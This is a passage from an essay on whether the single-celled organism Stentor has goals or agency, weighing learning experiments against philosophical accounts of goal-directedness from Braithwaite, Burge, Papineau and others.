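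Sensitisation combined with habituation would also produce a rise followed by a fall. In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of cells contract at the first weak tap. Sensitisation adds 15 percentage points after the first strong tap and half the previous increase after each later one, approaching a total of 30. Habituation subtracts two points after each pair of taps. The response rises to 40 per cent at the fourth weak tap, then declines to 20 per cent by the sixteenth (author's calculation). Cells that receive only weak taps never become sensitised, so their response just declines. Comparing paired taps with weak taps alone therefore can't separate the two explanations.

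A group that receives just as many strong taps, but unpaired with the weak ones, would separate associative learning from sensitisation. Rambler and another Russian report, Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению*, describe the group that received only weak taps, but neither they nor Refractor mention an unpaired group. Based on these three reports, sensitisation remains a plausible explanation.

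Naked Science reports that the effect depended on timing and was weaker when the gap between the taps was too long. This may reflect association, since a warning is less useful when it comes too early, but the response could also weaken without the cell having learned a link. The result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the time between pairs also changed. If the pairs still came every 45 seconds, a longer gap before the strong tap left the cell less time to stretch out before the next weak one, and a cell that is still contracted can't respond properly. If the pairs came further apart, any sensitisation had longer to wear off.

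A fairer test would give every cell one weak and one strong tap in each three-minute cycle. The strong tap would follow the weak one after one second in half of the cells (the paired group) and after 90 seconds in the rest (the unpaired group), leaving enough time for the cells to stretch out before the next tap. The unpaired cells would receive each weak tap sooner after a strong one, so they should respond to it more if sensitisation fades with time. If the cells learn the link between the taps, the paired group should respond more instead. A third group could receive only strong taps before a single weak test tap, to measure how much the strong taps alone sensitise the cells.

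It would also help to use a warning other than a weak tap. A weak tap and a strong tap probably act on the same channels, so a change in those channels could affect the response to both. In Pavlov's experiments, by contrast, the bell was nothing like the food. A change in temperature or a harmless chemical might work for Stentor, but dim light might not, since light can itself make the cells contract. McGivernLab's *Events*, which announces a November 2026 workshop on cognition in microbes, describes it as unresolved whether methods designed for animals apply straightforwardly to such small organisms.

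### What a learned link would add

If better controls confirm the result, a Stentor cell that used to contract mainly at strong taps can learn to contract also at a weak tap that regularly comes before a strong one. Habituation alone cannot produce this change, because it weakens a rule without changing its trigger. The response is still the same contraction, and the cell could store the learned link as a change in how strongly the weak tap drives it. The cell would then still have a single level of conditional rules.

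One could argue that such a cell represents the coming strong tap, because its altered state would make it contract early and would in a sense be wrong if the strong tap never came. But a changed trigger that represents nothing could produce the same behaviour. Even if the cell did represent the next tap, that would not mean it represents what contracting achieves. In the pairing experiment, the strong tap arrives one second later whether or not the cell contracts. To test whether a cell learns about the results of its own actions, an experimenter would have to make the strong tap depend on whether the cell contracts.

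## Accounts of goals that require no inner representation

All the Stentor behaviour covered so far could come from a single level of conditional rules. This counts against the cell having goals only if a system must represent a goal to have one. Many biologists and philosophers reject that requirement. Some define goals by the pattern of a system's behaviour, and others by what an organism must do to stay alive. The philosopher Tyler Burge describes a primitive kind of action in which the whole organism must act but doesn't have to perceive or represent anything.

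### Persistence and plasticity

In 1945 the biologist E. S. Russell listed the marks of what he called directive activity. It usually stops when it reaches its goal and continues if it doesn't. If one method fails, the organism may use another, and the organism can reach the same goal from different starting points. Stentor fits this list well. It stops responding when the carmine is gone and has several responses available if the carmine stays.

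The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave a more exact version in 1953. Suppose that a system starts in state *e*, and let *f* stand for the conditions around it over some period. Together, *e* and *f* determine a chain of events, which may or may not end in the goal *G*. Braithwaite's "variancy" is the set of conditions under which it does:

*V* = {*f* : the chain that starts from *e* under *f* ends in *G*}

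The behaviour is plastic if *V* has more than one member. If *G* is that the irritant no longer reaches the disk, *V* for an anchored Stentor includes a small cloud that it can avoid by bending and a lasting cloud that it has to swim away from. *V* doesn't include a dish full of irritant, where neither response would help. Braithwaite thought this way of describing behaviour useful because someone who has learned *V* from past cases can predict the result without knowing the chain of causes that will produce it.

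Later accounts usually pair plasticity with persistence. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea define persistence as the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find that course from different starting points. Their example is a dung beetle leaving a dung pile with its ball. The beetle resumes its course after going round an obstacle, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts.

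In 2020, McShea and Lee tried to make the two properties measurable. To measure persistence, an investigator must specify a course, a disturbance and a rule for deciding whether the system has returned. The bead experiment allows a rough measurement for Stentor, with each contraction taken to mark a disturbance. The cells kept to their course after about 75 per cent of contractions if that course is staying anchored, but after only the other 25 per cent if it is getting away from the beads (author's calculation). Both figures are correct, but they can't be used to identify Stentor's goal, because the investigator had to choose a goal before measuring anything.

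### Feedback and what Stentor might regulate

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed negative feedback as the mechanism of purposeful behaviour. In negative feedback, a system acts to reduce the gap between its present condition and a target. A homing torpedo, for example, corrects its course using signals from the ship it is chasing. They also distinguished feedback from prediction. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba, as far as they could tell, just follows whatever it is reacting to.

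A simple equation describes this kind of control. If *y* is the quantity that the system regulates, *y*\* is the target and *d* is the push from a disturbance, then

d*y*/d*t* = *d* − *k*(*y* − *y*\*)

The constant *k* measures how strongly the system corrects itself. Without a disturbance, *y* returns to its target. Under a steady disturbance *d*, it settles *d*/*k* away from the target, so stronger correction leaves a smaller error.

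Stentor's escape responses also form a feedback loop, because each can reduce how much irritant reaches the disk. The loop needs no memory, since a cell with fixed thresholds would straighten up once bending had reduced the irritation. A leaky integrator or a four-state machine would also produce this feedback. We therefore couldn't tell from negative feedback which of these mechanisms Stentor has, and the feedback wouldn't add a second level of control.

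It is harder to say which variable the loop regulates. The variable an organism keeps steady may differ from the one that matters to its survival. The philosopher Larry Wright argued this using the example of plankton that swim up and down each day. According to Wright, experiments with artificial light show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, but they benefit from the steady oxygen supply that normally goes with it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the benefit is more likely to be something else that goes with light, such as safety from predators, but he agrees with Wright's general point.

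The artificial light was useful because it separated light from what usually accompanies it. Jennings did something similar when he provoked the escape sequence with particle-free solutions, so Stentor can't be regulating only the number of particles on its disk. The solutions don't share a chemical either. The regulated variable could be something inside the cell that all of these irritants affect, such as the voltage across its membrane. This control may have evolved because it helps the cell avoid injury, even if the cell can't measure injury.

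However, defining the goal by an internal variable also creates a problem. When *S. coeruleus* habituates to taps, its membrane voltage changes less in response to each one. If the goal were to keep that voltage steady, habituation would achieve it just as swimming away does, even though the tapping continues. Most people would call only swimming away an escape. To justify this distinction, a feedback account has to place the goal in the cell's surroundings, but we can't infer that location from the cell's behaviour alone.

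The cell's fullness is a clearer candidate. Schaeffer's cells took less food as they filled up and presumably took more again after digesting it. Let *F* be fullness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the cell eats at a rate of *a*(1 − *F*) and digests at a rate of *F*. Its fullness settles at *a*/(*a* + 1), which is 0.75 if *a* is 3. When half the prey disappears, *a* falls to 1.5 and fullness falls to 0.6, a drop of 20 per cent. If the cell took the same share of the available prey however full it was, its fullness would drop by 50 per cent (author's calculation). Adjusting its intake therefore makes the cell's fullness less dependent on the supply of prey. Nobody has measured how steady Stentor's fullness is when the supply changes, but an experimenter could count the prey inside cells kept at different densities of food.

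### The marble in the bowl

A marble pushed to any point on the side of a bowl also returns to the bottom. If the bowl is full of thick oil, the marble's position near the bottom follows the feedback equation above, with *y*\* at zero. So this behaviour alone isn't enough to tell a marble from a control system.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a third requirement, orthogonality, to persistence and plasticity. He wanted to exclude the marble but keep cases such as the control of water in human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure, but it is usually taken to mean that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. The marble doesn't meet it, because when the marble is two centimetres up the side of the bowl, the laws of physics allow only one force pulling it back. A thermostat does, because the heating in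 a room at 17 degrees can be on or off, depending for example on whether someone has cut the thermostat's wire.

Stentor meets this requirement. A tap that makes a fresh cell contract may have no effect on a habituated one, so physics doesn't tie the response to the stimulus the way it ties the pull on the marble to its position. But thermostats meet it too, and so would a device that contracted whenever a spring-loaded switch closed.

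The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program, chiefly in the genes, guides it to an endpoint, and that feedback only makes it more precise. On this view a swimming bacterium has the goal of reaching more oxygen, and Stentor's escape would count as goal-directed too. Nagel replied that the human knee-jerk also follows a program but doesn't seem to have a goal. This objection is serious for Stentor's contraction, which may be only a reflex. Nagel also objected that nobody can observe the program when judging whether a process has a goal. Okasha rejects this argument because how we recognise goal-directedness is a separate question from what makes a process goal-directed.

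Babcock and McShea respond to the marble differently. They accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity directs it to the bottom, but they deny that it has agency. On their account, a larger structure, or "field", guides every goal-directed thing inside it. The beetle's field is the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and beetles wearing small shields that block their view of the sky can't find their way from the pile. A system has agency to the extent that the fields guiding it lie inside the system itself. Agency therefore comes in degrees, and Babcock and McShea extend it even to hurricanes, in which the rotation of the whole storm shapes the eye.

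They also conclude that the bacterium *E. coli* has more agency when it wanders aimlessly, away from any food gradient, because nothing outside is steering it. *E. coli* alternates between straight runs and random tumbles, and makes longer runs where there is more food. By the same reasoning, a Stentor swimming through clean, uniform water would have more agency than one escaping from carmine. This reverses the view of Jennings's admirers, who took the escape sequence as evidence of agency.

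Field theory also fits some Stentor responses better than others. A cloud of carmine affects when the cell bends, but the direction depends on the cell's anatomy, so the cloud guides the cell much less than the sky guides the beetle. *E. coli* is a closer comparison, since its food gradient doesn't set the direction of a tumble either. The gradient influences how long the bacterium swims between tumbles, much as the carmine influences how long Stentor keeps changing its response.

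### Norms from staying alive

A thermostat can fail to keep a room at 19 degrees, but this matters to the owner and not to the thermostat, which will last just as long in a cold room. If a Stentor fails to feed, it dies. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used this kind of difference to define agency in a 2009 paper, *Defining Agency*. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, instead of depending on an observer to draw the boundary.
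- **Asymmetry of interaction.** The system must itself adjust its exchanges with its surroundings, at least some of the time.
- **Norms.** These adjustments must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system's own need to keep going.

Stentor easily meets the first condition, since it builds and repairs the membrane that encloses it. It also meets the second. When an electromagnet jolts the dish, the jolt moves the cell, but the contraction that follows uses the cell's own energy and changes its contact with the water. Ciliary reversal is a better example, because the cell makes its own feeding current and can briefly reverse it.

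The third condition is harder to apply. Swallowing carmine is a failure by the standard of nourishment, even if Stentor has no representation of food that could be mistaken. Allowing for error without representation is an attractive feature of the account. But a rule can usually serve an organism's needs without the organism adjusting anything in response to them. There is evidence of such adjustment in feeding, since a cell that has eaten becomes more selective. There is much less evidence of it in escape, because nobody has shown that a cell's need for food changes how long it tolerates an irritant. On a strict reading, then, feeding is better evidence than escape that Stentor is an agent.

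Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio take a similar approach, which they call organisational. As Babcock and McShea describe it, a bacterium climbing a food gradient is minimally agential because its movement helps to keep the bacterium going. Babcock and McShea think that Moreno and Mossio would probably not say the same of a bacterium swimming aimlessly outside a gradient, though they themselves see more agency in that swimming than in the climbing. Applied to Stentor, Moreno and Mossio's approach would make the escaping cell the better agent, while Babcock and McShea's would favour the cell swimming in uniform water.

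A common worry about such accounts is that they make every living thing an agent. An oak builds its own boundary, and during a drought it closes the pores in its leaves, which reduces water loss and helps keep it alive. Barandiaran and his colleagues could accept that the oak is an agent, or they could require faster or more varied adjustments. If they accept it, calling Stentor an agent tells us little more than that it is alive and regulates itself, which Loeb would have had no reason to deny. If they require more, self-maintenance is no longer enough for agency, and they have to explain why speed or variety should matter.

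Reproduction causes a different problem, because organisms often reproduce at their own expense. Male *Antechinus*, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically that their bodies break down, and they die soon after the breeding season. This is a failure by the standard of self-maintenance, but it can produce more offspring. A Stentor reproduces by dividing in two, which makes it unclear whether the original individual has maintained itself or ceased to exist. A defender could say that the norm belongs to the lineage, but this would replace the individual's need to keep going with something closer to natural selection.

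Fulda offers another account of agency without cognition, using bacteria as the test case. He argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata but are not fully cognitive either, because they lack a thinker's open-ended ability to respond to reasons. He defines agency as an organism's capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that its surroundings present to an organism of its kind. For example, a water plant offers Stentor a place to attach and a snail something to eat.

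On this account Stentor looks like a natural agent, because it attaches to suitable surfaces, catches prey and leaves harmful water. But it is hard to tell whether it responds to an affordance or to a cue that usually accompanies one. Stentor also swallows carmine, for example, which does not nourish it. Fulda could reply that a capacity to respond to food can be imperfect, as it is in people, who sometimes eat poisonous mushrooms. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens his contrast between natural agents and machines. A finite-state machine can respond to cues, and if the cues are reliable enough, its responses will usually suit the opportunities and dangers around it.

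### Burge's primitive agency

*Primitive agency and natural norms* (Burge, 2009) defends a form of agency that needs neither perception nor representation. Burge begins with examples of activity, such as eating, swimming, navigating and mating. He thinks these are all "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central behavioural capacities and not just from one of its parts. He offers this as a guide to the examples and not as a definition. Pollon's doctoral thesis, *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), examines Burge's account in detail.

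Burge counts it as action, for example, when a feeding *Paramecium* turns its whole body so that the side with the opening to its gullet faces the food. He treats the widening of the gullet as something only a part of the cell does, and he doesn't count the movement of proteins through the membrane as behaviour at all. He also recognises passive behaviour, such as shivering, sneezing or a deer freezing in the headlights, which he attributes to the whole organism but doesn't count as action.

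Stentor's swimming would count as action on Burge's account, and so would its eating, which combines a feeding current, a posture and swallowing. The sorting of a single particle by cilia in the funnel would probably count as the activity of a part rather than of the whole cell. Contraction, which shortens the whole cell, is much harder to classify. It involves the whole organism and usually serves a function, but the same could be said of a sneeze. Burge would have to decide whether contraction comes from central capacities, even though Stentor has no brain in which to look for them.

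Pollon argues that this problem affects the whole account. Burge suggests that, in large animals, the central processes are roughly those the central nervous system controls. But the nervous system also controls shivering and sneezing, which Burge classes as passive. In a single cell, the nearest equivalent might be the nucleus, but it helps regulate almost everything the cell does. If "control" means something more direct, the nucleus doesn't control swimming, which depends on the membrane, the cilia and sometimes the cell's internal skeleton. These structures are also involved in processes that Burge doesn't count as action. Pollon concludes that control in single cells is too spread out for any one structure to be what distinguishes action from other behaviour.

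Pollon considers the defence that Burge has identified a real category and that later research will find its exact boundary, just as people could recognise water before they knew its chemical formula. He replies that this would protect the account from any possible evidence. Someone who thinks that action requires beliefs and desires could adopt Burge's list and keep only the cases that involve them, while someone who thinks that anything moving independently is an agent could extend the list. Pollon argues that an account is trivial if it fits both views.

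Pollon's objection is convincing against Burge's distinction between action and passive behaviour. Contraction in *Stentor* is a good example. We already know a good deal about how the cell contracts, and it is hard to see what further discovery would show whether the contraction was an action. The objection is weaker against Burge's broader claim that an organism can do something as a whole without representing anything. A critic of that claim needs to explain why a hunting *Paramecium* isn't doing anything, or show that it has representations.

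Pollon proposes a more testable standard, which he calls utopic behaviour. An organism meets it by moving towards the best overall place for it, given several needs that may compete. His examples are the swimming alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*, which both use several cues to find a position that balances their needs. It is unclear whether Stentor does the same, since a single local cue could explain where it settles.

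The table applies the main accounts to four cases (author's application).

| Case | Persistence and plasticity | Negative feedback | Barandiaran and colleagues | Burge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Goal-directed, unless Nagel's third requirement applies | Follows the same equation, but has no separate control process | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Room with a thermostat | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Not an agent | Not an agent |
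| Oak | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Probably an agent | Not an agent, since Burge thinks plants don't normally behave |
| Stentor | Goal-directed | Goal-directed, with no sign of prediction | Agent, more clearly in feeding than in escape | Agent when it eats or swims; unclear when it contracts |

### Does agency explain anything?

In 2025, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued that this kind of agency has no useful role in biology. They mainly argue against the claim that organisms direct themselves in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One depends on mental representations, which people and perhaps some other animals have. The other is adaptation, which requires explaining both how the mechanism works and why selection favoured it. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that agency would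 be needed to explain.

DiFrisco and Gawne don't think that persistence and plasticity identify goals. Animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, and living things tend to stay in contact with the ground, but neither outcome is a goal. If a defender says that only beneficial outcomes count, DiFrisco and Gawne ask how we can tell what is beneficial without considering survival and reproduction, which would bring natural selection back in. They use *Antechinus* to show how far human intuition about benefit can mislead.

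These accounts also offer an alternative to talk of choice. A multistable system has several patterns of activity that it tends to stay in, and chance or a change in conditions can move it from one to another. *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce, because two regulatory proteins detect these sugars and control the necessary genes. Heated fluids also switch between patterns of flow, and we don't usually call this choosing. Stentor could be multistable too, with feeding, contraction and swimming as its patterns. Explaining why the cell "decides" to leave would then mean finding what raises or lowers the chance of a switch.

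They also argue that a biologist can block an ion channel or change the temperature and see what happens, but can't remove a cell's agency while leaving its parts unchanged. They add that no one can disturb the whole cell without disturbing its parts, so an experiment can't show that "the cell as a whole", rather than its parts, caused a response. This argument is correct but limited, and Stentor research supports it, since neither Wood's recordings nor the drug experiments on habituation required a theory of agency.

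DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the argument that, because human agency evolved gradually, bacteria must have a little of it. Birds evolved flight gradually too, but it doesn't help to say that their wingless ancestors could fly a little. This comparison counts against inferring agency in Stentor from evolution alone, but not against defining a minimal form of agency and then checking whether Stentor has it, as Barandiaran and his colleagues do. DiFrisco and Gawne largely accept this. They note that accounts based on self-maintenance define agency by processes that biologists can explain without that concept, and conclude that it isn't indispensable there. So they have shown that calling Stentor an agent adds nothing to an account of how it meets the three conditions, but not that it fails to meet them.

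Defenders can answer that selection explains where a capacity came from, not what the organism can do now. If an exact molecular copy of a Stentor formed by chance, it would feed and escape as well as the original despite having no evolutionary history. Desmond and Huneman contrast the older view, in which past selection explains what a trait is for, with an "agential approach", in which behaviour makes sense only in light of the whole organism's goals. The copy supports the agential approach if selection is the only alternative. But DiFrisco and Gawne also appeal to mechanisms, and the copy would have the same mechanisms as the original.

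Braithwaite's point about prediction is a better defence. DiFrisco and Gawne concede that attributing agency can help when nobody knows how a system works, although they think biology is well past that stage. Research on Stentor is only partly past it, since nobody has identified the molecules behind the escape sequence. Someone who assumes the cell is trying to get out of harmful water can predict that it will probably end up elsewhere, even with an untested irritant. This assumption is useful but crude, because it doesn't predict that the cell will contract before it leaves or that a habituated cell will ignore a tap. Simple models of thresholds and internal states can cover both.

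Babcock and McShea could object that their version of goal-directedness does connect with experiments, because the fields are physical and an experimenter can block them, as with the shields over the beetles' eyes. DiFrisco and Gawne would presumably welcome the experiment and call it an ordinary study of causes. Babcock and McShea would partly agree, since they describe field theory as compatible with mechanistic explanation and say it doesn't predict which things are goal-directed. The remaining dispute is largely about whether "goal" is a good name for what such experiments find.

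Okasha suggests that talk of goals may be a valuable heuristic even if it isn't literally true, so biologists could keep the word without settling that dispute. Evolutionary biologists already talk this way when they say that female rats kill malformed young because they don't want to waste resources on them. The suggestion resembles Kant's view that we have to think of organisms as if they had purposes, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when that helps to predict it. Jennings said something similar about attributing hunger to *Amoeba*. On this view, a biologist may say that Stentor is trying to escape, but not as an explanation of how it does so.

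To make a stronger claim, a defender would need a case in which the goal predicts something that the cues don't. Fulda's account suggests where to look. If Stentor responds to food as an opportunity, and not only to the feel of a particle, its choices should follow nourishment even when texture is misleading. An experimenter could spend several weeks giving cells nourishing particles with the texture of glass and useless ones with the texture of *Euglena*. Schaeffer's month-long carmine trial suggests that the cells would keep choosing by texture, but it tested only how they treat useless particles.

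## Levels of conditional control and the representation of goals

A Stentor that picks its food by texture follows a rule that works because food with the right texture is usually nourishing. The philosopher David Papineau's *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) ranks simple control systems by the form of their rules, adding one ingredient at each level. We can use his ranking to ask which ingredients Stentor has, and whether any of them amounts to representing a goal.

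### Papineau's ranking

The lowest system follows the rule *do R* whatever happens. The next acts only under a certain condition (*if C, do R*). Papineau then adds a need, such as hunger (*if C and need D, do R*). An organism with several needs may have to settle which one to act on, so the next system follows such a rule only when D is its dominant need. Above that, the organism's experience of reward changes the rules themselves. In all these systems, each rule leads from a condition to a response. None of them is capable of means-end reasoning, which uses general information about what leads to what and can combine separate pieces of it to find a response for which the organism has no rule.

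The table gives a Stentor rule for each case (author's examples).

| Form of control | Stentor rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do R | Keep the feeding current going | Against it as a full description |
| If C, do R | If tapped, contract | Against it as a full description |
| If C and need D, do R | If food touches the mouth and the cell is unfed, swallow | Supports it, though from few cells |
| The same, for the dominant need | If prey and an irritant arrive together, feed if hunger is stronger than danger; otherwise contract | Silent |
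| The same, with rules altered by reward | If bending has stopped this irritant before, bend first next time | Silent on escape; weakly against it in food choice |
| Means-end reasoning | Work out from separate facts that a new response will lead to clean water | Silent; no known behaviour requires it |

Even the feeding current varies, because the cilia around the mouth beat weakly when the cell is full and reverse briefly when it is irritated. The rule "if tapped, contract" describes a cell fairly well before it habituates, but afterward the cell no longer contracts at the same tap.

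Hunger fits the rule that includes a need, but other internal states may not, because not all of them are needs. In *Human Minds* (2003), Papineau defines a drive as a state whose purpose is to produce behaviour that helps get a specific outcome, such as food or safety. The chemical change behind habituation makes a cell less likely to contract, but it doesn't push the cell towards any outcome.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett draws a similar distinction between a thermostat, which has something like a desire, and a Coke machine, which doesn't, even though its response to a coin can depend on its internal state. Stentor probably has states of both kinds. A trace of its last contraction would resemble the Coke machine's record of the coins it has received. Its fullness resembles the temperature of a room with a thermostat, because a change in fullness alters feeding in a way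 that tends to reverse the change.

Hunger also affects several parts of feeding at once. Hungry cells spread their disks, skip the first sorting of particles and tolerate more prodding around the pouch. Hunger therefore looks more like a drive than it would if it changed only the threshold for swallowing, although the effects could have separate causes.

Irritation is harder to place in the ranking. If it builds up inside the cell, we could call it a stored stimulus, and so part of the condition C. We could also call it a drive to get away, since its purpose in Papineau's sense is presumably to get the cell out of harm. The chemistry would be the same either way, so a cell's rank depends partly on how we describe it.

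### Choosing between needs

Two needs can affect behaviour at once without competing. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, a review of Kim Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World*, Papineau (2004) discusses sparrows that call others to join them at a risky feeding site, and mating chimpanzees that suppress their cries to avoid detection. Sterelny took such blends of motives as a sign of an advanced system. Papineau expects them in all animals, because one motive has to take over only when the motives call for incompatible behaviour.

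Bending is a blend of this sort, since it lets Stentor dodge a small cloud while it keeps feeding. Contraction folds up the disk, so the cell can't feed while it contracts. But the cell could settle that conflict with a fixed priority, without comparing the two needs.

Suppose hunger *h* and irritation *x* both run from 0 to 1. A cell with a fixed priority contracts whenever *x* is above 0.5, however hungry it is. A cell that follows its dominant need contracts whenever *x* is greater than *h*. A starved cell (*h* = 0.8) with an irritation of 0.6 contracts under the fixed priority but keeps feeding if it follows its dominant need. A full cell (*h* = 0.2) with an irritation of 0.4 contracts only if it follows its dominant need.

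Researchers have hardly tested this in Stentor. Schaeffer's hungry cells tolerated more poking near the mouth, but a local change in sensitivity could explain that.

A positive result would also be a smaller step than it sounds, because "*x* is greater than *h*" is still a condition. We could restate the rule as "if irritation passes a threshold that rises with hunger, contract". A general way of finding the dominant need is more useful to an organism with many needs. An organism with a separate rule for each pair of needs would require *n*(*n* − 1)/2 rules, which is one for two needs but 45 for ten. If it instead gave each need a strength on a common scale and acted on the strongest, ten strengths would be enough for ten needs. Stentor may have so few needs that a common scale would save it very little.

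### Reward and the order of the levels

Reward alters a rule only if its effect outlasts the episode in which the reward came. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) therefore excludes from learning by reward any behaviour that reward or punishment affects only in the moment, such as pulling back from a shock. An organism that learns from reward responds better the next time it meets a similar situation. By this standard, the escape sequence isn't learning from reward, even though the cell keeps changing its response until the irritation stops.

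Nobody appears to have tested whether a Stentor favours a response that worked in an earlier episode. The closest thing to a test in feeding is Schaeffer's month-long trial with carmine and ink, in which the cells never learned to refuse the useless grains.

Godfrey-Smith revises Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test". In Dennett's tower, Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures can try out options internally before acting, and Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to adopt what others have discovered. Godfrey-Smith adds Humean creatures, which learn that one event predicts another without needing a reward for anything they do.

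Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 survey of learning in invertebrates. Taken at face value, it shows that every animal that can learn from reward can also learn associations between events, but not the reverse. For example, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, learns associations, but the survey lists no learning from reward for it. The two abilities may form something like a tower, with learning from reward on top. He is cautious about this, because experimenters may have used the wrong stimuli, and journals are less likely to publish failures.

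He also found it hard to distinguish the two kinds of learning. If an animal does something and then gets food, it may learn that the action brings food, or it may learn that the experience of doing it predicts food, as a bell can. The same difficulty would arise if a Stentor came to bend more often after bending had stopped an irritant.

Godfrey-Smith excluded habituation as too minimal and set aside the old reports of conditioning in *Paramecium* as apparently discredited. On that basis, Stentor would be only Darwinian. But his chapter came out before Gershman and colleagues reopened the question in 2021 and before the 2026 experiment that paired weak and strong taps. If better controls confirm that result, Stentor will count as Humean. The ability to learn associations would then either be much older than animals or have evolved more than once.

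Papineau's ranking has no separate place for a cell that learns to contract at a warning. Such a cell has acquired a new condition for an old response, without any reward and without choosing between needs. Stentor could have this ability and still have no way of finding its dominant need, so we shouldn't assume that an organism with one ability also has every ability ranked below it.

### Combining separate facts

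In *Human Minds*, Papineau illustrates the limits of separate rules with an imaginary primate. It shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators when threatened. If a predator appears and the primate has no apples, it won't shake a tree to get some, because only hunger triggers the shaking. In a sense it has all the information it needs, but it can use each piece only within one rule. The problem would be the same if it had learned both rules from reward instead of inheriting them.

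The best candidate for means-end reasoning in Stentor is the behaviour of a detached cell that backs out through the far end of its tube when there is carmine at the open end, as if it were finding another exit. The cell could do this without any information about the tube, by following a rule such as "if the disk meets an irritant, reverse the cilia". Reversing the cilia pushes an unattached cell backwards, and inside a tube that takes it towards the far end.

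It can be just as hard to tell with animals. Camp and Shupe (2017), in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, describe a rhesus monkey, the only one in a troop of about 1,000 that could open the local coconuts. It carried them to a concrete dock and threw them down in a distinctive way. The monkey may have reasoned that a hard surface would crack them, or it may have dropped one there by luck and repeated what worked.

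Papineau has had trouble saying what sets human reasoning apart. In a preprint, *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think* (2001), he argued that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach an end, whereas people can learn a new means by observation. In *Human Minds* he rejects the related idea that animals can't combine separate facts to arrive at new behaviour, citing Pavlov's dogs. A dog that has learned to associate a bell with food will approach the bell when it rings, even if neither it nor any ancestor has ever gained by approaching a bell. In Papineau's view, the dog has combined "bells come before food" with "approaching food leads to eating".

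A Stentor that contracted at a weak tap it had learned as a warning might be combining two pieces of information in this modest sense. The weak tap would activate the state that a strong tap normally produces, and that state would cause the contraction. Or the weak tap might have become a stronger trigger for contraction, without the cell combining anything. The pairing experiment measured only how many cells contracted, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

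### Serving an end without representing it

A rule can serve an end if the end explains why the organism has the rule. Suppose that some of Stentor's ancestors contracted when jolted, and that predators ate fewer of them than of those that didn't. The ones that contracted passed the tendency on to their descendants. Safety then explains why cells contract today, but nothing in the cell has to represent safety, just as nothing in a duck's webbed foot has to represent water.

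Papineau would accept this history but draw a different conclusion. On his "teleosemantic" theory, the content of a state depends on the conditions it needs to carry out its biological function. If a drive evolved to bring about outcome O, it represents O. A disposition to do B in condition C, given that drive, then represents that doing B in C will produce O.

One could object that the organism has only a disposition to behave and stores nothing like a statement. Papineau replies that a disposition must have a physical basis. This basis interacts with the drive and with what the organism perceives, and it affects behaviour as a stated premise would in simple practical reasoning.

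If Stentor's hunger is a real drive, then on this theory the hunger represents food, and a hungry cell that swallows carmine has made a mistake. The theory usefully explains how such a simple organism could be wrong about something. But it also implies that an organism with a drive almost automatically represents an outcome, whether or not it can compare outcomes before acting. Papineau's primate represents, in his sense, that shaking trees produces apples, but it can't use this fact against a predator. Two people who agree about how Stentor works might therefore disagree about whether it has goals, one saying it does because it represents food and the other saying it doesn't because it can't choose actions by their outcomes.

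The philosopher Ruth Millikan coined the term "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, for states that describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. For example, a passing fly causes a state in a frog that makes it turn its head and snap its tongue, and that state never leads to any other behaviour. Camp and Shupe give "food-to-eat" and "predator-to-avoid" as examples of such combined states in simpler creatures. Pollon notes that Millikan finds the most elementary sort of representation even in single-celled organisms.

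The voltage change that follows a tap could be a pushmi-pullyu state in Stentor, with content something like "danger, so contract". That content would be false when the jolt comes from a harmless electromagnet. But the state has no separate part that represents the result of contracting and that the cell could retain while looking for another way to achieve it. So even if we call the state a representation, it fits inside a single conditional rule.

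In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley emphasizes that an intentional agent separates means from ends, so it can try one means, fail, and try another to the same end. Stentor's escape sequence seems to fit this description, but Hurley also holds that perception leads to action only in the context of the agent's intentions and at least a primitive practical rationality. If a Stentor moves from bending to contraction because irritation has built up, it changes its means but doesn't choose the new one for what it will achieve.

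### Cues and reusable information

Sterelny distinguishes detection systems, in which a single cue sets off a particular response, from decoupled representations. A decoupled representation is more like a belief, because it is not tied to a particular response and can guide different actions in different circumstances. In his example, a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert.

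Stentor does well on a simple count of responses, because carmine can lead it to swallow, bend, reverse its cilia, contract or swim away. But Sterelny credits Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith with an objection to such counts. The monkey may have one state for a nearby eagle and another for a distant one, each with its own fixed response. Similarly, a few grains in the pouch and a dense cloud over the disk may be separate cues for Stentor.

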